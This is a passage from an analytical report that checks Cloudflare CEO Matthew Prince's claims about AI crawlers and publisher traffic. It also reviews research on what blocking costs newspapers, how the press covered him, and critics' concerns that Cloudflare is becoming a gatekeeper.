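Prince's figures rose in 2026. In March he told the South by Southwest festival that traffic was 50 times harder to get from Google than ten years earlier, 3,500 times harder from OpenAI and 65,000 times harder from Anthropic (transcript in Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what’s next?*). He said that eighteen months earlier, which would be September 2024, the figure for Google had been 20, but his blog post in July 2025 had put it at almost 10.

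A multiple of 50 means a ratio of 100:1 by that post's method. Radar's highest reading for Google in 2025 was 30:1, and TechnologyChecker (2026), using Radar data, gives 5:1 for May 2026.

In June 2026, Prince told Axios that click-throughs from Google were 10 times harder to get than four years earlier. He put the figure at 1,500 times for OpenAI and 70,000 times for Anthropic. The last two look like ratios from 2025 that he had not divided by two, since 1,500:1 was his usual figure for OpenAI and Radar showed 70,900:1 for Anthropic in late June 2025. He also told an AI summit that OpenAI took 3,700 pages per visitor and Anthropic 500,000, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. Those numbers match Radar's highest values for 2025, so they describe the year's worst days and not a typical month.

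Radar's ratio for Anthropic was meanwhile falling fast, from 11,122:1 in May 2026, according to TechnologyChecker, to below 2,000:1 by June, according to AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026). OpenAI's was 857:1 in May. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) has the newest figures, with Anthropic at 484:1, below OpenAI for the first time. Perplexity's ratio had risen from 111:1 in January to 4,049:1.

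SEOmator reports that ChatGPT's links had stopped passing on the header Radar uses to count visitors. So OpenAI's ratio can rise even if just as many people click. Chatbots still send few visitors by any of these measures. In May 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity together accounted for 0.29 percent of the search referrals Radar observed, compared with almost 88 percent for Google, according to TechnologyChecker.

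### Searches that end on Google

Prince gave the Council no source for his claim that Google answered 75 percent of queries on its own page. In June he attributed the figure to Cloudflare. According to The Decoder, he said the company had observed it six months earlier and that AI Overviews might have raised it to 90 percent.

His July blog post gives a different origin for the figure. He wrote that "researchers have found" that the answer box kept 75 percent of mobile queries on Google. The number links to a post about zero-click searches on the blog of a company called Scrum Digital. The figure therefore covered only phones and came from outside Cloudflare.

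The 90 percent figure was Prince's estimate. Cloudflare could not have measured it from its traffic, because a search that ends on Google sends no request to the sites of Cloudflare's customers. Zhao and Berman cite a Pew Research Center finding that people click on fewer links when an AI summary appears, which supports the direction of his claim but not the number.

### The 416 billion blocked requests

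At WIRED's event in December, Prince said Cloudflare had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since July 1, Search Engine Land reported. That is about 2.7 billion a day, or 31,000 a second. Cloudflare handled an average of 81 million requests a second in 2025, according to Belson, so roughly one request in 2,600 was a blocked request from an AI bot. This ratio understates AI crawling because the 81 million includes every image and script browsers load. AI bots, not counting Googlebot, made 4.2 percent of requests for web pages.

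A blocked request means that Cloudflare refused a crawler's request. The number of blocked requests can't be read as the number of articles saved from copying, because a crawler may request the same page many times, and the AI company may already have had the text or got it elsewhere. The total does show that blocking was heavily used and that crawlers kept trying. It can't show how much the July launch changed, because many customers were already blocking crawlers by then.

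Prince also said that Google saw 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI. This is in line with Cloudflare's published data for July 2025, when Googlebot made 39 percent of search and AI crawler requests and OpenAI's training crawler made 11.7 percent. But Cloudflare's figures count requests rather than distinct pages, so ten requests for the same page count as ten.

### What blocking costs a publisher

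Publishers that block AI crawlers, as Prince advised, may lose some of their own readers. Zhao and Berman, of Rutgers and the Wharton School, studied how traffic changed at newspapers that had tried to block the crawlers.

Zhao and Berman used old copies of each site's robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Newspapers had added AI crawlers to this file at different times, mostly from the middle of 2023. For each week, Zhao and Berman compared the change in visits at newspapers that had started blocking with the change at those that started later or never did. The difference is the effect of blocking if visits to both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

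The paper's first version, from December 2025, reported that monthly visits to big publishers fell by 23 percent. The fall was 14 percent in a panel that records the browsing of American households and so leaves out bots. The revised version, from April 2026, uses weekly visits and looks only at the first six weeks after blocking. It puts the loss at about 7 percent in three separate sources of traffic data. The household panel estimate is imprecise, ranging from a 15 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

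Several checks support the revised result. The two groups' traffic had not diverged before the blocking, and when Zhao and Berman gave the newspapers random blocking dates, the decline disappeared. Of the 24 newspapers that blocked, 19 changed nothing else in the file at the time. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned those newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of going to their sites directly. Lost clicks from chatbots are a less likely cause because chatbots sent so few.

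The loss may not last. The estimates stay negative, but after about 20 weeks they are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Smaller publishers, ranked 101 to 500 by traffic, showed no loss. The main analysis ends before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so it covers a time when far fewer people got their news from AI answers.

These newspapers relied on crawlers obeying robots.txt. Cloudflare's blocks don't depend on the crawler's cooperation, so they could cause a larger loss of mentions. A licence fee could be worth more to a newspaper than 7 percent of its visits, but Zhao and Berman measured only traffic.

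Prince also wanted publishers to block together. When one newspaper blocks alone, a chatbot can cite a competitor that is still open, and any readers the competitor gains widen the measured gap. If all newspapers blocked, the chatbot would have no open competitor to cite, but the method can't estimate the effect of that because it compares newspapers that block with newspapers that don't.

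## How the press covered him

Most reports in 2025 printed Prince's traffic figures as he gave them. In the spring, reporters had little to check them against, because Cloudflare did not publish crawl-to-refer ratios until July 1 or a monthly series until the end of August. But some reports altered his claims, mostly by shortening them or using a stronger verb.

### The Council talk, retold twice

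Search Engine Land's article *Cloudflare CEO* covered the Council on Foreign Relations talk in May. It included every ratio from the talk and ended with a long, accurate quotation, so readers could compare the summary with his words. According to the headline, AI was "killing the business model of the web". Prince had told the Council that AI would change that model, and that the model couldn't survive "unless there's some change", which left open the possibility that it could.

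Search Engine Land's long quotation, labelled "the full quote", starts partway through his answer. Asked about Cloudflare's own business, Prince had first talked about customer support, spotting cyberattacks and running AI models on Cloudflare's network. Omitting that opening makes it seem that he came to the Council to talk about publishers. Search Engine Land also wrote that Cloudflare was trying to work out how to help fix the problem, but Prince had only said, "part of what we're thinking about is that."

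TechSpot, a technology news site, then published its own version, apparently based on Search Engine Land's article. Search Engine Land had shortened three of Prince's sentences and marked the cuts with ellipses. TechSpot printed the same shortened sentences without the ellipses, as if he had spoken them that way. One cut removed his remark that Altman "can't be a sucker", on which he based his case for blocking every AI company at once.

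TechSpot repeated Google's 6:1 ratio and the figure of 75 percent of queries. It said Prince had "revealed" the second figure, though he had given no source for it. It left out the numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic, saying only that AI companies' ratios were far above Google's. The article opened with the view that AI and zero-click searches were killing the web's business model and named Prince among those who held it, though "killing" was a headline writer's word. It did mention the counterargument that a quick answer drawn from several sites is convenient for the person asking.

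The press covered Prince's CNBC interview later that month in a similar way. AIM Research endorsed his ratios, writing that he "has numbers to back up" what many content creators felt. PPC Land repeated his statement that Google's crawl rate had not changed, but Cloudflare's later data for that spring contradict it. PPC Land's 2026 explainer, *Crawl-to-referral ratio*, was more sceptical and found that his spoken figures and Radar's "do not reconcile cleanly".

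### Reports that added a check

Axios reported Prince's June figures from Cannes. The Decoder printed the same ratios but cautioned that Cloudflare's own business depends on a healthy web. It also quoted the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, who had called AI companies' licensing payments to publishers "pure lobbying". If Jarvis is right, the payments buy goodwill, so their size is a poor guide to what AI companies would pay in the market Prince wanted.

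The most useful check on a number came in February, when Shontell explained how Cloudflare had calculated the ratios and why Anthropic's was bound to look bad. She also warned that much of Prince's plan depended on "best-case scenarios". In November, Edwards wrote that Prince "claims" a ratio of 20:1 for Google, asked Google for comment, and noted that search specialists disagree about whether refusing Gemini can hurt a site's ranking. But he did not compare that ratio with Radar's monthly figures, which had been public for more than two months.

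Lichtenberg, reporting on Fortune's September panel, cited Neil Vogel of People Inc., who said Google's share of his company's traffic had fallen from around 65 percent to the high 20s. A publisher's own figure is better evidence of lost readers than a crawl ratio, although Google's share can also fall because other traffic has grown.

City A.M., a London business newspaper, applied one of Prince's 2025 ratios to an earlier period. In *The man on a mission to save the internet*, Lyon wrote that ChatGPT had transfixed the world with answers that took 1,500 crawls for every visitor it sent. ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out in November 2022.

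Several outlets also treated the two parts of the July launch as one. Any customer could block crawlers, while pay per crawl was a private test. But Digiday described pay per crawl as a tool for blocking crawlers, and *Cloud Splitter* (Vaughan, 2025), in Fast Company, said that clients who signed up for it could block them. Prince's own wording contributed to the confusion. Nicoud, in *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of “zero-click” content*, quoted him as saying that Cloudflare was changing the default "to block AI crawlers unless they pay". In the same sentence, Prince claimed the support of "a majority of the world's leading publishers and AI companies". Nicoud did not question this, although the only AI companies selling answers on Cloudflare's list of supporters were small.

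### From news items to profiles

Cloudflare keeps a list of its press highlights. Most of the items from the first half of 2025 are about cyberattacks, technical products and appointments. At least ten from July to October are about AI and the business of the web, including pieces by The Economist and the BBC. Cloudflare chose the items, so the list also reflects what the company wanted people to notice.

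By autumn, many of the articles were about Prince himself. Digiday called him publishing's "accidental guardian", City A.M. described him as "on a mission", and TIME put him on its list of influential people in AI. In introducing an interview with him, Vaughan admitted that the July launch had been "catnip to the media, Fast Company included".

Digiday's profile is the most detailed, and it is friendly, with several paragraphs on his dinner parties. Apart from Prince, it quotes two Cloudflare executives by name and one each from The Atlantic and Condé Nast, both of which had backed the launch. The publishers' comments still matter, because the only other support for Prince's claim that AI companies had begun offering more money is his own word. Geoff Campbell of Condé Nast said Cloudflare had strengthened publishers' position in negotiations. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive,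 agreed but said that some AI companies "can still get in the windows".

### The conversion story

TIME, City A.M. and Digiday tell the same story about how Prince came to the subject. Media executives complained to him about AI companies, and he rolled his eyes because he thought the media always complained about new technology. In Lyon's version, he remembered thinking, "They're such Luddites." Then he looked at Cloudflare's data and was alarmed. The story makes him more persuasive because he presents himself as a sceptic who changed his mind after seeing the data.

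Press accounts give different dates for the start of Prince's involvement. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the calls began 18 months earlier, in early 2024, and Prince told Masters of Scale the same that summer. Digiday says he looked at the data nearly two and a half years before its article, around the middle of 2023. Lyon says publishers approached him in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Prince may have been remembering different conversations.

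A bigger problem is that the data in the story don't fit its dates. TIME and Digiday both attribute what Prince found to AI Overviews, but Google launched that feature in May 2024, after every date they and Lyon give for the first complaints. Prince told Masters of Scale that Google's older answer box had made traffic about three times harder to get, and that AI Overviews had since made it almost ten times harder. If he checked soon after the first calls, he saw a much smaller effect than the profiles report.

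Digiday also reports how Cloudflare developed the message. Dane Knecht, the company's chief technology officer, said Prince had talked about his vision for at least a year before he "found his voice" at the Munich conference DLD in January 2025. By then Cloudflare had already hired Will Allen, a former Adobe executive, to develop products for publishers. Colleagues regarded July 1 as a largely symbolic public marker for work that had been going on quietly. Cloudflare held a party for publishers the night before, on the 88th floor of One World Trade Center.

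Digiday's profile repeats one of Prince's lines without quotation marks. After giving Google's ratio, Prince often said "that's the good news" before moving on to OpenAI and Anthropic, as he did at the Council in April, on Masters of Scale in the summer and in Lisbon in November. The profile uses the line at the same point.

### Who stood to gain

When asked about his motives, Prince usually answered that Cloudflare needed a healthy internet. He told WIRED that the web's decline threatened the company's existence. HotHardware's *Cloudflare CEO Slams Google After Thwarting 416 Billion AI Bots* quotes him as calling the future he wanted "the best thing for our business", because it would bring Cloudflare more customers.

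That is a real interest, but Cloudflare had a more immediate one because it was offering the remedy. Its July press release ends with a legal notice to investors that mentions the potential to attract customers and "expand sales to existing customers" through the new products. Such notices are routine, but this one is hard to reconcile with Campbell's assurance to Digiday that Prince was not after "some near-term business advantage".

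Prince presented Cloudflare as neutral. "We're not an AI company," he told a Bloomberg conference in London, and "We're not a media publisher" (*Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince is pushing UK regulator to unbundle Google’s search*). But he personally owned a newspaper, and in April he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that, at some level, "Cloudflare's always been an AI company", though it would never describe itself that way. He made a better argument for neutrality in London when he said that 80 percent of AI companies were customers. Cloudflare sells to both AI companies and publishers, so it has a reason not to alienate either.

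Several outlets that covered or hosted him belonged to companies that had backed the July launch. The press release names Fortune, Condé Nast, O'Reilly Media, TIME and Third Door Media, which publishes Search Engine Land, but not Axios, Business Insider, Digiday, City A.M. or Fast Company. Shontell disclosed in February that Fortune had business partnerships with ProRata and Perplexity, but neither Lichtenberg nor Edwards later mentioned that Fortune had supported the launch. Two of Prince's fellow speakers on Fortune's September panel, Vogel and ProRata's Bill Gross, had also given quotes for the press release. Janice Min of Ankler Media was warier, recalling that Meta and Google had once offered publishers deals too, and then "took everything".

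Support for the launch does not seem to have determined how carefully an outlet reported. Fortune sought Google's side and TIME hedged Prince's figures with "he claims", while TechSpot, which is not on the list of supporters, did neither. Search Engine Land's article came out before the launch. Any publisher could gain if AI companies had to pay, whether or not it had signed on to the launch. Some writers were open about this interest. Lyon mentioned that his newspaper benefited from search traffic, Gizmodo's reporter preferred Prince's hopeful future as "a fellow journalist", and O'Reilly, in *AI's Swiss Cheese*, wrote that his company depended on reaching customers.

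### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

The sharpest criticism came eight days after the launch, from two members of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, objected that one company would decide which crawlers counted as AI bots for a large part of the web. Cloudflare writes and updates the list of these bots. They asked whether a new crawler that competed with a Cloudflare partner might "conveniently end up on the block list". They also expected small sites to lose most, because a big publisher can sell a licence while a small one may vanish from the data that AI models use.

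Hogg and Hwang overstate Cloudflare's reach when they write that more than 82 percent of the web uses it to detect bots. They also say that only about 20 percent of websites use Cloudflare at all, so the higher number must be its share among sites that buy bot detection. Rather than rely on Cloudflare, they wanted to extend robots.txt so that any site could state which AI uses it allowed. That would spread control more widely, but they concede that some AI crawlers ignore the file, so sites would still need someone to enforce their wishes. Prince told Masters of Scale that Cloudflare was working with standards bodies on rules for responsible crawling.

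Other critics worried about site owners who would never look at the setting. Lily Ray, a search specialist, told Nicoud that blocking by default was "a bit dangerous for sites that don't understand the implications". AdMonsters' *Cloudflare's AI Tollbooth* compared Cloudflare's position to Apple's and Google's in app stores, and warned that small retailers could disappear from AI shopping tools. It quoted Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, who said ChatGPT and Perplexity had been very good for his business. But Vercel sells a service, so a chatbot that recommends it may bring in a customer, while a news site has less to gain when a chatbot summarises its article.

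Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) called the launch a win for publishers, but asked whether The New York Times could charge several times as much per crawl as a local paper. It also cited Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, who had warned that barriers against crawlers mean more logins and captchas for human readers. Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare Declares Content Independence* (2025) was more favourable. It described the policy as enclosure, the old word for fencing off common land, but said AI companies would gain predictable access and a lower risk of lawsuits.

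Some doubted that Cloudflare could keep bots out. Lucky Gunasekara, whose Project Sentinel monitors more than 8,300 publishers' sites, told Nicoud that the project had found over 1,700 bots, while most publishers targeted only 17. He asked what Cloudflare could do about an operator that hid its bots behind 100,000 internet addresses. Allen replied that such crawlers generally use tools Cloudflare can recognise from patterns across its network. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubted that the payment system would work. He said investors had put billions of dollars into similar go-betweens in the 1990s and none had succeeded.

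When Bob Safian, host of Masters of Scale, said that pay per crawl sounded like a toll, Prince replied that big publishers would make their own deals and Cloudflare might broker only the smaller ones. His reply answers the worry about payments but not the one about the list of crawlers. In the same interview, he threatened AI companies that evaded blocks: "we're taking away your car, you're not allowed to drive on the road anymore." Publishers told Digiday they feared that Cloudflare could become another monopoly. Thompson thought Prince was "the good guy" for now.

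At the Council in April, Prince had described a more drastic use of Cloudflare's position. A French court had ordered Cloudflare and Google to block any website it listed, worldwide, through their free services that help browsers find sites. Prince said Cloudflare had suggested to Google that both companies threaten to turn off their services in France unless the dispute was resolved within thirty days. He noted that French air traffic control, the trains and the government all used Cloudflare. Google declined. Prince presented this as defending the open internet. Neither Search Engine Land nor TechSpot mentioned it in their reports of the talk.
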